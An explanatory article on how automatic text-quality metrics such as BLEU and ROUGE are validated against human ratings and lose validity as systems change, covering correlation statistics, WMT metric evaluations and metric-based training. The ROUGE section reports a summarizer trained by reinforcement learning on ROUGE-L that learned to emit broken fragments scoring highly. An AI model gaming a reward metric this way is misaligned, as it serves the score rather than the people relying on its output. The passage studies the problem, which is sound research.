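# How automatic metrics validated against human judgment lose validity over time

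## What does it take to validate a metric against human judgment?

An automatic metric is a formula or computer model that scores a text without a human judge. Such metrics came into common use in machine translation. BLEU, from 2002, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, which is a human translation of the same source. ROUGE, from 2004, does something similar for summaries. Some later metrics, such as BERTScore, use neural language models to compare texts, while others, such as COMET, are trained on human ratings. Researchers now also prompt large language models to grade texts. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, researchers use automatic metrics to score explanations of a model.

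A BLEU score of 35 is evidence of quality only because researchers compared BLEU scores with people's ratings and found that they correlated. This comparison is a validation of the metric. Researchers often validate a metric once, early on, and then rely on it for years while the systems they test change greatly. If the metric's agreement with human judgment falls during that time, it has lost validity, even if the metric itself hasn't changed.

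### Why not simply ask people?

Developers use automatic metrics mostly because human evaluation takes so much work. The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's largest regular comparison of systems, and Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, give the number of ratings and the average time per rating for fourteen language pairs. By those figures, the roughly 106,000 ratings took about 2,100 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The 2026 round was of similar size. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems. Each round evaluates only that year's systems, and a developer who wants to know whether a recent change helped cannot wait for it. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality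 Annotation*, name the delay to model development as a main reason for wanting automatic scores.

A validation study has to show that a metric can stand in for human raters. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, describes a procedure borrowed largely from WMT. Researchers collect outputs from several systems, have people rate them, run the metric on the same outputs, and compute how well the two sets of scores agree. Wei recommends using at least five systems, because no correlation can reach statistical significance with fewer, and including both weak baselines and strong systems built in different ways. Claiming that a new metric beats an old one also requires a significance test on the difference between their correlations. When WMT applied such a test to Chinese–English metrics in 2017, nine tied for first.

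The choice of systems can bias the validation. WMT25 used automatic metrics to help choose which systems human raters would evaluate, with a target of 18 per language pair. If the metrics wrongly ranked a good system near the bottom, human raters might never see it, and the validation data would then contain no evidence of the error.

### Measures of agreement

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when each system is a point with a human score x and a metric score y:

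r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. A pair of systems is concordant if the metric and the human raters put the same system ahead, and discordant if they disagree. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that are concordant. When no scores tie, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so the two carry the same information. A metric that ordered each pair at random would score about 0 on tau and about one half on pairwise accuracy.

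The choice between them can decide the verdict. Suppose five systems receive these average scores:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 33 |
| C | 72 | 31 |
| D | 74 | 34 |
| E | 76 | 32 |

Pearson correlation is 0.99, but pairwise accuracy is only 7 of 10 and tau is 0.4. Without system A, which nobody would consider using anyway, Pearson falls to exactly 0 and pairwise accuracy to 3 of 6. The metric can separate a terrible system from the rest, but it ranks the other four no better than chance. Pearson was high with A included because A lies so far from the average that it alone supplies four fifths of the sum in the numerator. Pairwise accuracy is less sensitive to outliers, but A raised it too, since four of the seven correct pairs were comparisons with A.

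WMT relied on Pearson correlation for years, and Wei recommended it in 2019. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) traces the move away from it to 2020 work by Mathur and colleagues on outlying systems, after which pairwise accuracy was adopted. WMT has since switched to soft pairwise accuracy. Plain pairwise accuracy treats a tiny difference between two systems the same as a large one. The soft version compares p-values to check whether the metric separates two systems with about the same statistical confidence as the human ratings do. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two versions gave nearly identical scores, but the soft one sorted the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups and the plain one into 10.

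### Whole systems and single outputs

All of this was at system level, where each system has one score averaged over a whole test set. The same statistics also apply at segment level, to single outputs, each usually a sentence or a paragraph.

At the segment level, a researcher can either pool all the translations and compute a single correlation, or compare only translations of the same source segment and then average the results. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) calls these options "Global" and "Segment-Wise". Hard source texts tend to get worse translations, so with pooling, a scorer that only detects hard texts can correlate with human ratings without judging any translation. WMT deliberately includes such scorers, called sentinels. One uses only the source, and another uses only the translation. A genuine metric should beat both by a clear margin.

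A metric's rank can differ between system level and segment level. At WMT25, the language model GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a judge, tied for first at system level with a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.849. At segment level it scored 0.489, slightly below the 0.494 of the sentinel metric, which had no access to the source. The two levels use different statistics, so their scores can't be compared directly, but the rankings can. YiSi-1, an older metric that compares word meanings with a reference, came first at segment level but only in the fourth group at system level.

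Averaging probably explains why a metric can rank systems well even when its scores for single segments are unreliable. If the segment errors are random, they cancel out over hundreds of segments and leave a usable ranking. Errors that favour one kind of system do not cancel out. A good system-level result therefore supports using the metric to choose between two systems, but gives much weaker grounds for trusting its score for a single translation.

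### How people give their ratings

On the human side of the comparison, three protocols have dominated recent work in translation.

In direct assessment, raters, who can be crowd workers, give each output a single score on a slider from 0 to 100. The organisers then express each score as a deviation from that rater's average, which corrects for strict and lenient raters, and take the mean over many raters.

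In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and give it a category and a severity, rather than scoring the translation directly. A formula then turns the marks into a score, usually with a penalty of one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

In error span annotation (ESA), raters mark errors as minor or major without categorizing them, then give a score from 0 to 100 with the errors in view. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which introduced the protocol, reported that raters agreed with each other more than under MQM and took 32% less time. WMT25 used ESA for most of its language pairs. WMT (2026) changes the standard again by ranking metrics against "contrastive" ESA, in which raters see several translations of the same document side by side.

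These protocols differ in what they measure as well as in cost. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared crowd workers' ratings with MQM judgments by professionals who could read the whole document, and found a low correlation. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) tests a more thorough protocol, RATE, on translations that WMT had already evaluated with ESA. The RATE annotators found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators had found 21% of the errors that the RATE annotators marked. Validating a metric against one set of annotations therefore does not validate it against the other.

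### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. BLEU is perfectly reliable, since the same texts and settings always produce the same score, but that doesn't make it valid. Human judgment has a stronger claim to validity than any formula because it is what the metric is supposed to track, but raters don't reliably give the same text the same score twice.

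At WMT25, all annotators for a language pair rated a common set of translations, so the organisers could correlate their ratings with one another. The correlations ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic. The correlation was 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.28 for English–Japanese, which had about forty annotators each, most of them professional translators or linguists with experience of this work. Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the annotators' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed.

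The 0.96 is also suspect. Almaghout and colleagues estimated that 60% of the Egyptian Arabic translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety, which the instructions said to score as zero. Human raters applied this rule consistently. As with system A in the worked example, a large group of zeros produces a high correlation even if the raters disagree about the rest. The language models tested as judges gave these translations high scores. For nearly all the other language pairs, agreement was below 0.667 on Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that corrects for chance. By convention, 0.667 is the minimum for even tentative conclusions, though Almaghout and colleagues doubt that such a strict threshold suits a task this subjective.

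*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) measures the noise in human ratings. When two professional translators scored the same English–Japanese translation, their scores differed on average by 13 to 20 points out of 100, depending on the set-up. When the same translator scored a translation again, the two scores differed by 5.5 to 14 points. The two best systems were less than one point apart in every set-up. Detecting a difference that small requires averaging over many segments, and even then the result still depends on the set-up. The professional human translation ranked fifth of ten when translations were shown one at a time, but third when three were shown together.

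Noise of this kind limits how closely any metric can correlate with human ratings. If two raters correlate at 0.17 and their errors are independent and equally large, a metric that measured the true quality of every translation would correlate with a single rater at only the square root of 0.17, about 0.41. A low segment-level correlation may therefore result from noise in the ratings. A metric can also agree with raters more closely than they agree with each other without being a better judge of quality. Almaghout and colleagues found that two language models did so for English–Japanese, but they warn against treating this as a reason to replace human annotators. Using more raters per segment would raise the limit on correlation, but human rating is expensive, which is why metrics are used in the first place.

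### What a validation result covers

The measured agreement between a metric and human judgment depends on every part of the validation study. The worked example showed that adding one system can change the result, and this also happens with real data. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of validations and reports that agreement varies with the dataset, the references and the quality of the systems. Several metrics are better at spotting bad systems than at separating decent ones from good ones. The paper also lists where each metric was validated, including BLEU on Chinese–English translation at system level and ROUGE on news summaries from 2001 to 2003. Many people have since used both metrics in very different settings.

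The kind of text also matters, including the direction of translation. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that BLEU's agreement with human judges was close to random from Spanish into Esperanto and moderate from Esperanto into Spanish. Small samples are another problem. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares nine systems under two test conditions, and the tau of simple overlap metrics is 0.67 in one and 0.89 in the other. Nine systems make only 36 pairs, so this seemingly large gap comes from just four of them.

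A validation result therefore applies to a specific combination of metric, systems, type of text and rating protocol. A metric can lose its validity even if its formula never changes, because translation systems improve, test texts get longer and harder, and raters receive new instructions.

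## How well did BLEU track human judgment, and where did it stop?

BLEU counts the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a translation shares with one or more references, for n from 1 to 4. For each length it computes a precision:

pₙ = matching n-grams in the translation / all n-grams in the translation

The matches are "clipped": an n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in a reference, so repeating a common word does not help. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

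BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the translation's length c exceeds the reference's length r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without it, a system could get a perfect score by producing only a few words that were very likely to match the reference. BLEU scores run from 0 to 1, though people often multiply them by 100. For a whole test set, BLEU adds up the n-gram counts over all sentences before dividing.

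Suppose the reference is "the minister left the room before the vote began", and a system produces "the minister left the room before the start of the vote". Eight of its eleven words match. "Start" and "of" do not occur in the reference, and "the" occurs four times in the translation but only three times in the reference, so clipping removes one. Seven of the ten two-word sequences match, five of the nine three-word sequences, and four of the eight four-word sequences. The translation is longer than the reference, so BP is 1 and the score is 0.61. Here are three other possible outputs for comparison:

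| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the minister left the room before the start of the vote | 8/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 4/8 | 1 | 0.61 |
| of the vote start the minister left the room before the | 8/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 4/8 | 1 | 0.61 |
| the minister left the room before the vote ended | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 1 | 0.86 |
| the minister left the room | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

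The correct paraphrase gets the same score as a jumble of its own words, and the translation with the wrong meaning scores higher than both. Extra references help a little because they add acceptable wordings. But BLEU mostly relies on averaging, so it can rank systems despite such errors if the errors affect all the systems about equally.

### The first validations

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 and tested it on five Chinese-to-English systems. In a 2018 blog post, *BLEU-Human Correlation is Increasing*, University of Aberdeen computer scientist Ehud Reiter reports that BLEU correlated at 0.99 with judges who knew only English and at 0.96 with bilingual judges. These correlations are very high, but five systems is a very small sample, the fewest Reiter accepted when reviewing studies of this kind.

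A year later, Coughlin (2003), at Microsoft Research, ran a larger check, comparing 124 human evaluations with BLEU and a close variant of it. The scores closely tracked human judgment, even with a single reference translation, as long as the test data stayed the same or the sample was large enough. Coughlin also suggested a reason for the agreement: judges who lack context or knowledge of the subject may fall back on something like counting matching phrases. If so, BLEU's early agreement with human judges came partly from their using a similar shortcut.

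### Tuning systems to BLEU

From 2003 developers also used BLEU to build systems. A statistical translation system of that period combined several models. One might score how well each English phrase translated a foreign one, another how fluent the English was, while a simple word count favoured longer or shorter output. Bertoldi, Haddow and Fouet (2009), in *Improved Minimum Error Rate Training in Moses*, give the standard rule for combining them:

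e* = argmaxₑ Σ λᵢ hᵢ(e, f)

Here f is the source sentence, e a candidate translation, hᵢ the score from model i and λᵢ the weight on that model. The system outputs the candidate with the highest weighted sum of scores.

*Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced what became the standard way to choose a translation system's weights for a given metric. The system first translates a tuning set and keeps a list of the best candidates for each sentence. The algorithm then varies the weights along a line. BLEU depends only on the top candidate for each sentence, so it stays constant until a top candidate changes, and then it jumps. Gradient-based methods therefore don't work. But each candidate's weighted sum changes linearly along the line, so the algorithm can calculate exactly where the top candidates change, compute BLEU once for each interval between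 those points, and move to the interval with the highest BLEU. It repeats this in other directions, translates the tuning set again with the new weights, and starts over.

Tuning adjusted only a few weights. *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010) used 14 for Chinese–English and 16 for Arabic–English. Adjusting them could shift the balance between the system's models, but it couldn't add new phrases or change the model of fluent English. Tuning to BLEU wasn't even very good at raising BLEU. On new Chinese text, a system tuned to a version of BLEU that stops at three-word sequences scored 0.74 points higher on ordinary BLEU than the system tuned to ordinary BLEU.

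Cer and colleagues also had crowd workers compare pairs of translations from the tuned systems, covering 200 sentences with three judgments per pair. For Chinese, the workers preferred the BLEU-tuned system 57.5% of the time over one tuned to TERp, a metric that counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. For Arabic, preferences were about even. Earlier studies had found that TERp correlated with human judgment better than BLEU did. The workers also preferred the BLEU-tuned Arabic system 62% of the time over one tuned to a version of METEOR, another metric, whose parameters other researchers had fitted to human rankings. So better validation against human judgment did not make a metric a better tuning target, and BLEU worked well as a target while systems had only a few weights to tune.

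### Systems that BLEU underrated

By 2006 translation researchers routinely claimed progress based on BLEU scores alone. That year Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

Callison-Burch and colleagues first counted jumbles like the one in the table. If a translation is cut wherever a two-word sequence fails to match the reference, shuffling the pieces doesn't lower the score. A translation with k words and b matching two-word sequences has at least (k − b)! such orderings. For the minister's exit that is 4!, or 24. For an 18-token sentence from a 2005 evaluation it is 8!, or 40,320, and for some longer sentences from the same evaluation it exceeds 10⁷³. The number shrinks as translations come closer to the references, and no real system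 shuffles its output at random, so the count shows only that BLEU could fail. They then examined two cases in which it did.

In the 2005 round of the yearly evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, the Arabic–English entry that human judges ranked first of seven came sixth by BLEU. One of its sentences said that Iran's Kharrazi "will not attend" a conference, where the reference translation had "would boycott". Two judges gave the sentence 5 and 4 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it kept. The system that BLEU ranked second garbled the same sentence and left out the boycott. Its version scored 3 and 2 for meaning, yet it matched 27 single words in the reference, compared with 24 for the better translation, and about as many longer sequences.

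The squared correlation between BLEU and the judges' ratings of meaning was 0.14 with all seven entries and 0.87 without the underrated entry. That outlier made BLEU look useless, whereas the one in the previous section's five-system example made a poor metric look good. It was also the only entry that people had helped to write. English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. BLEU worked well among the other six, which were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same data, and most of which had weights tuned to BLEU.

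For the second case, Callison-Burch and colleagues ran their own test on French–English text from the European Parliament. They compared Systran, a commercial system that used hand-written rules, with two statistical systems. They trained one on all the available data, about 14 to 15 million words per language, and the other on a sixty-fourth of it, a fraction they chose so that its BLEU score would be just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system. Systran had the lowest BLEU score of the three. Koehn, one of the three authors, summarizes the human ratings in his slides *Statistical Machine Translation* (2007) as high for Systran and low for the weaker statistical system. The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to Systran, since the statistical systems were trained on the parliament's own phrasing and the references used it too. But BLEU comparisons usually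 favor the systems whose training data is closest to the references, an advantage that has little to do with quality.

Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for tracking changes to a single system, comparing systems of the same kind and tuning weights, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways. A year later, Koehn similarly held that a better BLEU score still indicated a better system during development, but that people had to make the final assessment.

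### Why did the published correlations rise?

For a long time, the published figures for BLEU's agreement with human judgment rose, whereas they should have fallen if BLEU had simply lost validity year by year.

Reiter, in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), collected 284 correlations from 34 papers, using a fixed search and inclusion rules of the kind common in medicine. Reiter adapted the categories for rating them from a German institute that assesses medical treatments. The institute accepts a stand-in measure, such as the amount of virus in the blood, only if it correlates well enough with the real outcome, such as how long patients live. Reiter counted correlations of 0.85 and above as high and those from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium. Most correlations were medium or high for whole translation systems, but they were poor for individual translations. For other kinds of text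 generation, they were poor for both whole systems and individual texts. Only one paper had compared BLEU scores for whole systems with how well people did a task using the output, and all its correlations were low or negative.

Ten of the papers reported results for the same task in successive years, translating news between German and English at WMT:

| Year | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
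| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The swings are large for a metric that did not change, and Reiter concluded that nobody could safely predict how well BLEU would agree with human judgment in a new setting. But the correlations also tended to rise over time. The German–English average was 0.39 over the first five years and 0.83 over the last five, and the English–German average rose from 0.25 to 0.52. In the blog post, Reiter plotted the median correlation for each year across all the translation studies and found the same rise. The original 2002 result was still the highest, and the correlations for individual texts did not improve.

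Reiter suggested three possible reasons. Human evaluations might have become less noisy, which would raise the correlation with any reasonable metric. Systems might have moved from bad to middling, and BLEU might work best on middling output. Reiter was more worried by the third possibility, that researchers may have stopped working on approaches that BLEU underrates because they could not publish or fund work with poor BLEU scores. The systems left to compare would then be the ones on which BLEU agrees with people. A reader of the post proposed a fourth reason, that human translators increasingly start from machine output, so the references have become more like machine translation.

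Reiter's review could not settle the question because many papers do not say what kind of systems they tested. The 2005 evaluation gives the third explanation some support, since removing its one unusual entry had the same effect that a whole field abandoning unusual systems would have. Some of the rise may also come from WMT's switch in 2014 from rank correlations to Pearson correlations, which outliers can inflate. The switch can't explain the whole rise, because the German–English figure had already reached 0.90 in 2013.

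### Agreement among the best systems

If Reiter's second explanation is right and BLEU works best on middling output, its agreement with human judgment should fall again as systems become very good. WMT's 2019 results fit that prediction for BLEU and other metrics. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) compared these metrics with direct assessment ratings in *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, whose subtitle names strong systems as a big challenge. Many metrics correlated well with the ratings when all systems were included. The correlation fell quickly when only the top few were included, according to *11-731 Project* (2019), a student project that set out to explain the result.

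This mattered because developers mostly need a metric to choose between good systems. But it is hard to tell how much validity BLEU had lost. When systems are close in quality, noise in the human ratings alone will lower any correlation. The earlier agreement may also have been partly spurious. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that outlying systems can inflate agreement, as in the five-system example. Where that had happened, BLEU had never ranked the top systems well, and the outliers had hidden this in the older validations.

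Kocmi and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, evaluated metrics for developers deciding whether to replace an old system with a new one. They therefore scored the metrics by pairwise accuracy, using human judgments of 4,380 systems, and argued that relying on BLEU alone had led to bad deployment decisions.

WMT adopted pairwise accuracy that same year, but it had expert ratings for only three language pairs. That left few pairs of systems to compare, and eight metrics tied for first place. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) reports that the eight included chrF, which counts matching character sequences much as BLEU counts words, but not the learned metric COMET. For 2022 the organisers kept pairwise accuracy, gave it a quarter of the total weight, and added 200 other comparisons across languages, kinds of text and levels of evaluation.

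### BLEU at WMT22

Under that scheme BLEU came 19th of 20 metrics, and the organisers put "Stop Using BLEU" in the subtitle of their paper. The human evaluation was stronger than in most earlier rounds. Professional translators or trained raters marked the errors in English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English translations of news, social media, e-commerce and customer chat. BLEU and similar metrics did worse than the learned metrics on all four kinds of text.

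Nearly all of the metrics ranked above BLEU were newer, so its low rank does not by itself mean that it had got worse. Pairwise accuracy is more informative, and Freitag and colleagues report it for two further sets of human ratings. In the first, bilingual raters, mostly professionals, scored each translation against the source text. In the second, crowd workers compared English translations with a reference, so they did not need to know the source language.

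| Metric | Bilingual raters, 564 system pairs | Crowd workers, 329 system pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX XXL (learned) | 0.862 (1st) | 0.620 (11th) |
| BLEU with a different word splitter | 0.748 (15th) | 0.669 (1st) |
| BLEU | 0.707 (17th) | 0.653 (4th) |

Compared with the bilingual raters, BLEU put about 165 of the 564 pairs in the wrong order, and the best metric about 78. Compared with the crowd workers, the ranking of the metrics nearly reverses. Freitag and colleagues blame the crowd ratings, arguing that the crowd set-up rewards workers for quickly matching a translation's wording to the reference without understanding either. Coughlin had suspected in 2003 that judges did something similar.

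The evidence here favours rejecting the human ratings that disagree with the newer metrics, although doing so is a little convenient for people who build and test metrics. Quality checks had already removed 63% of the crowd annotations, and no metric agreed with the remainder on more than 67% of pairs. First place and MetricX differ by only about 16 pairs in that column, while MetricX and BLEU differ by about 87 in the other. The ratings that make BLEU look good seem to be noisier and, like BLEU, they depend on the reference's wording.

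BLEU's standing fell as systems improved, but also because WMT moved to raters who read the source and mark errors. The published figures don't show how large each effect was, because nobody re-rated the 2005 systems under the newer protocols.

### BLEU in 2026

In 2022, for the first time since 2008, nobody submitted a new metric based purely on word overlap to WMT. BLEU remains in use, particularly for languages with few human ratings for training a better metric.

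*Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, the 2026 study in which BLEU's agreement was close to random in one direction, is a good example. For each of 100 sentences, an annotator picked the best and worst of three systems' translations, which gives about 300 pairs per direction. These are the shares of pairs that each metric ordered correctly:

| Metric | Spanish to Esperanto | Esperanto to Spanish |
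|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.522 | 0.668 |
| ChrF++ | 0.558 | 0.672 |
| COMET | 0.595 | 0.711 |
| MetricX | 0.663 | 0.708 |

With 300 pairs, 0.522 is statistically indistinguishable from chance. One likely reason is that Esperanto builds words by adding prefixes and suffixes to a fixed root. BLEU gives no credit for a word with the right root but one wrong ending, while ChrF++, an extension of chrF, still counts the characters that match. But a different person judged each translation direction, so some of the gap between the columns may come from differences between the annotators.

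These figures also concern single sentences, where Reiter had found that BLEU correlated poorly with human judgment in studies from before mid-2017, so they do not show a recent decline. BLEU did better on whole systems. The strongest and weakest systems were broadly the same under BLEU as under the other three metrics, and the annotators preferred the model that led on the automatic scores. The study nevertheless uses ChrF++ as its main metric, citing the WMT25 results, and reports its BLEU scores in an appendix.

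## What happened to ROUGE when summarizers were trained on it?

Developers of neural summarizers used ROUGE, BLEU's counterpart for summaries, as the reward for training whole networks, whereas BLEU had been used to set only a few weights in statistical translation systems. At least one of these summarizers learned to write broken sentences that scored very well. But ROUGE scores also stopped matching human judgments of summaries from systems that hadn't been trained to score well on it, so optimization can't be the only cause of the mismatch.

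Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced the metric in 2004 as a family of variants. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Whereas BLEU measures precision, ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the summary:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the reference

Recall suits summaries, which should contain the main points of the source. Recall does not penalize length, but the tasks on which Lin tested ROUGE all set a target length. Later studies often report an F-score, which combines recall with precision.

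ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the reference m and the summary n, then:

R = L/m, P = L/n, ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

With β = 1, recall and precision count equally. A very large β leaves only recall.

Suppose the reference is "police killed the gunman". Lin uses the first three of these candidates to compare the variants:

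| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| the gunman police killed | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| police killed the hostage | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The second candidate reverses the meaning, but only ROUGE-L scores it differently from the first. ROUGE-1 gives a perfect score to a scrambled sentence. On all three variants, the false report about a hostage scores at least as high as the first candidate, which is clumsy but true.

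### The first validation

Lin compared ROUGE with human ratings from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a summarization evaluation sponsored by NIST, for 2001 to 2003. The judges looked at each system's summary beside one human-written summary and estimated how much of the content overlapped. These are some of the Pearson correlations at system level, with one reference and no preprocessing:

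| Task | Systems | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article in 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One article in 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article in 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several articles in 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several articles in 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Several articles in 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

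ROUGE scores correlated very well with human scores for summaries of single articles in 2002, and much less well for summaries of several articles. Lin suspected that the human scores for the multi-article summaries were unstable because the judges had rated only 30 to 60 summaries per system. Outliers probably don't explain the high Pearson correlations, because Lin reports that rank correlations followed them closely.

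ROUGE's correlation with human judgment depended heavily on its settings. Ignoring common words such as "the" and "of" raised ROUGE-1's correlation on the 2001 multi-article task from 0.48 to 0.86. Lin tested 17 variants, and later researchers disagreed about which was best. According to Oliva and colleagues, Rankel and colleagues found in 2013 that ROUGE-4 did best on news and ROUGE-1 worst. Cohan and Goharian favoured ROUGE-3 for scientific articles in 2016, and Peyrard and colleagues got the best results from ROUGE-1 in 2017.

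The DUC ratings that Lin used measured content coverage, so they were no evidence that ROUGE measured how well a summary was written. This did little harm as long as nobody had a reason to write badly to raise the score.

### Training on ROUGE

A neural summarizer normally learns by predicting each next word of human-written summaries. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, saw two drawbacks. During training the model always continues a correct text, but in use it continues its own output, so errors build up. The training also penalizes any wording that differs from the human-written summary, although an article can be summarized well in many ways.

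They therefore trained a network on ROUGE-L directly, by reinforcement learning. For each article x, the model writes one summary ŷ by always taking the most likely next word, and another, yˢ, by sampling words at random according to their probabilities. The loss is:

L_RL = (r(ŷ) − r(yˢ)) · Σₜ log p(yₜˢ | y₁ˢ, …, yₜ₋₁ˢ, x)

Here r is the ROUGE-L score. If the sampled summary scores higher than the other one, the bracket is negative, so reducing the loss makes the sampled words more likely. If it scores lower, they become less likely. The loss has no term for grammar or factual accuracy.

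Paulus and colleagues also trained a third model on a weighted sum of this loss and the usual next-word loss. They expected the next-word part to keep the text natural. All three models summarized articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a standard dataset whose references are the bullet-point "highlights" that the news sites printed with each story. Five crowd workers then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10:

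| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst human ratings, including for relevance, which is closer to what the DUC judges had assessed. Its summaries tended to break into fragments towards the end. One, about a Formula 1 race, finished "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It still got a ROUGE-1 of 50, compared with 42 and 44 for the other two models' summaries of the same article. Even the isolated "And" counted as a match, because the reference contained an "and" that had not already been matched.

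The raters ranked the mixed model first. It also scored highest on ROUGE-2, which was not the reward, but by only 0.07 points. ROUGE-2 would not have been a safer reward, because when Paulus and colleagues trained on it, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The mixed model beat the ordinary model on all three ROUGE scores and on both human ratings, which is evidence that training on a metric doesn't always ruin it. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) reports a similar result for a system that picks sentences from an article and then rewrites them. The ROUGE reward trained the part that picks the sentences, so it could do little damage to the prose. Crowd workers compared 100 of the system's summaries with those of an earlier model and preferred the new ones for both relevance and readability.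 ROUGE seems to have been a useful training signal as long as something else kept the writing readable.

### ROUGE compared with a model of human preference

Paulus and colleagues compared three training methods but did not vary how hard they optimized. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI varied this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They used Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters had written. They collected about 65,000 human judgments of which of two summaries was better and trained a reward model to predict them.

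To compare ROUGE with the reward model as targets, the team used best-of-N sampling. A summarizer writes N summaries of a post, and the metric chooses the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimization, and nobody has to retrain the summarizer. Stiennon and colleagues went up to N = 2,048 and asked people how often they preferred the chosen summary to the human-written one. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and then declined faster. (Reward models also fail under enough optimization.)

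Choosing among the 2,048 summaries by ROUGE gave worse results than choosing by the reward model, even though ROUGE compared each summary with the human-written reference and the reward model had only the post to compare it with. Similarity to the reference was evidently not what made a summary good.

### Better summaries with lower scores

Stiennon and colleagues also used the reward model to train summarizers. People preferred the summaries from one of these, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times that size that wasn't trained on human preferences. Yet in the main comparison, the models trained on human preferences had slightly lower ROUGE scores than those trained without them.

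ROUGE matched the human labelers' preferences on only about 57% of pairs of summaries from the ordinary models. On pairs from the model trained on preferences, it matched them about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Nobody had optimized that model against ROUGE, so the metric lost validity without being gamed. The reward model still matched people's preferences on 62% of such pairs, so there were detectable differences, even if the better model's summaries were closer in quality and harder to tell apart.

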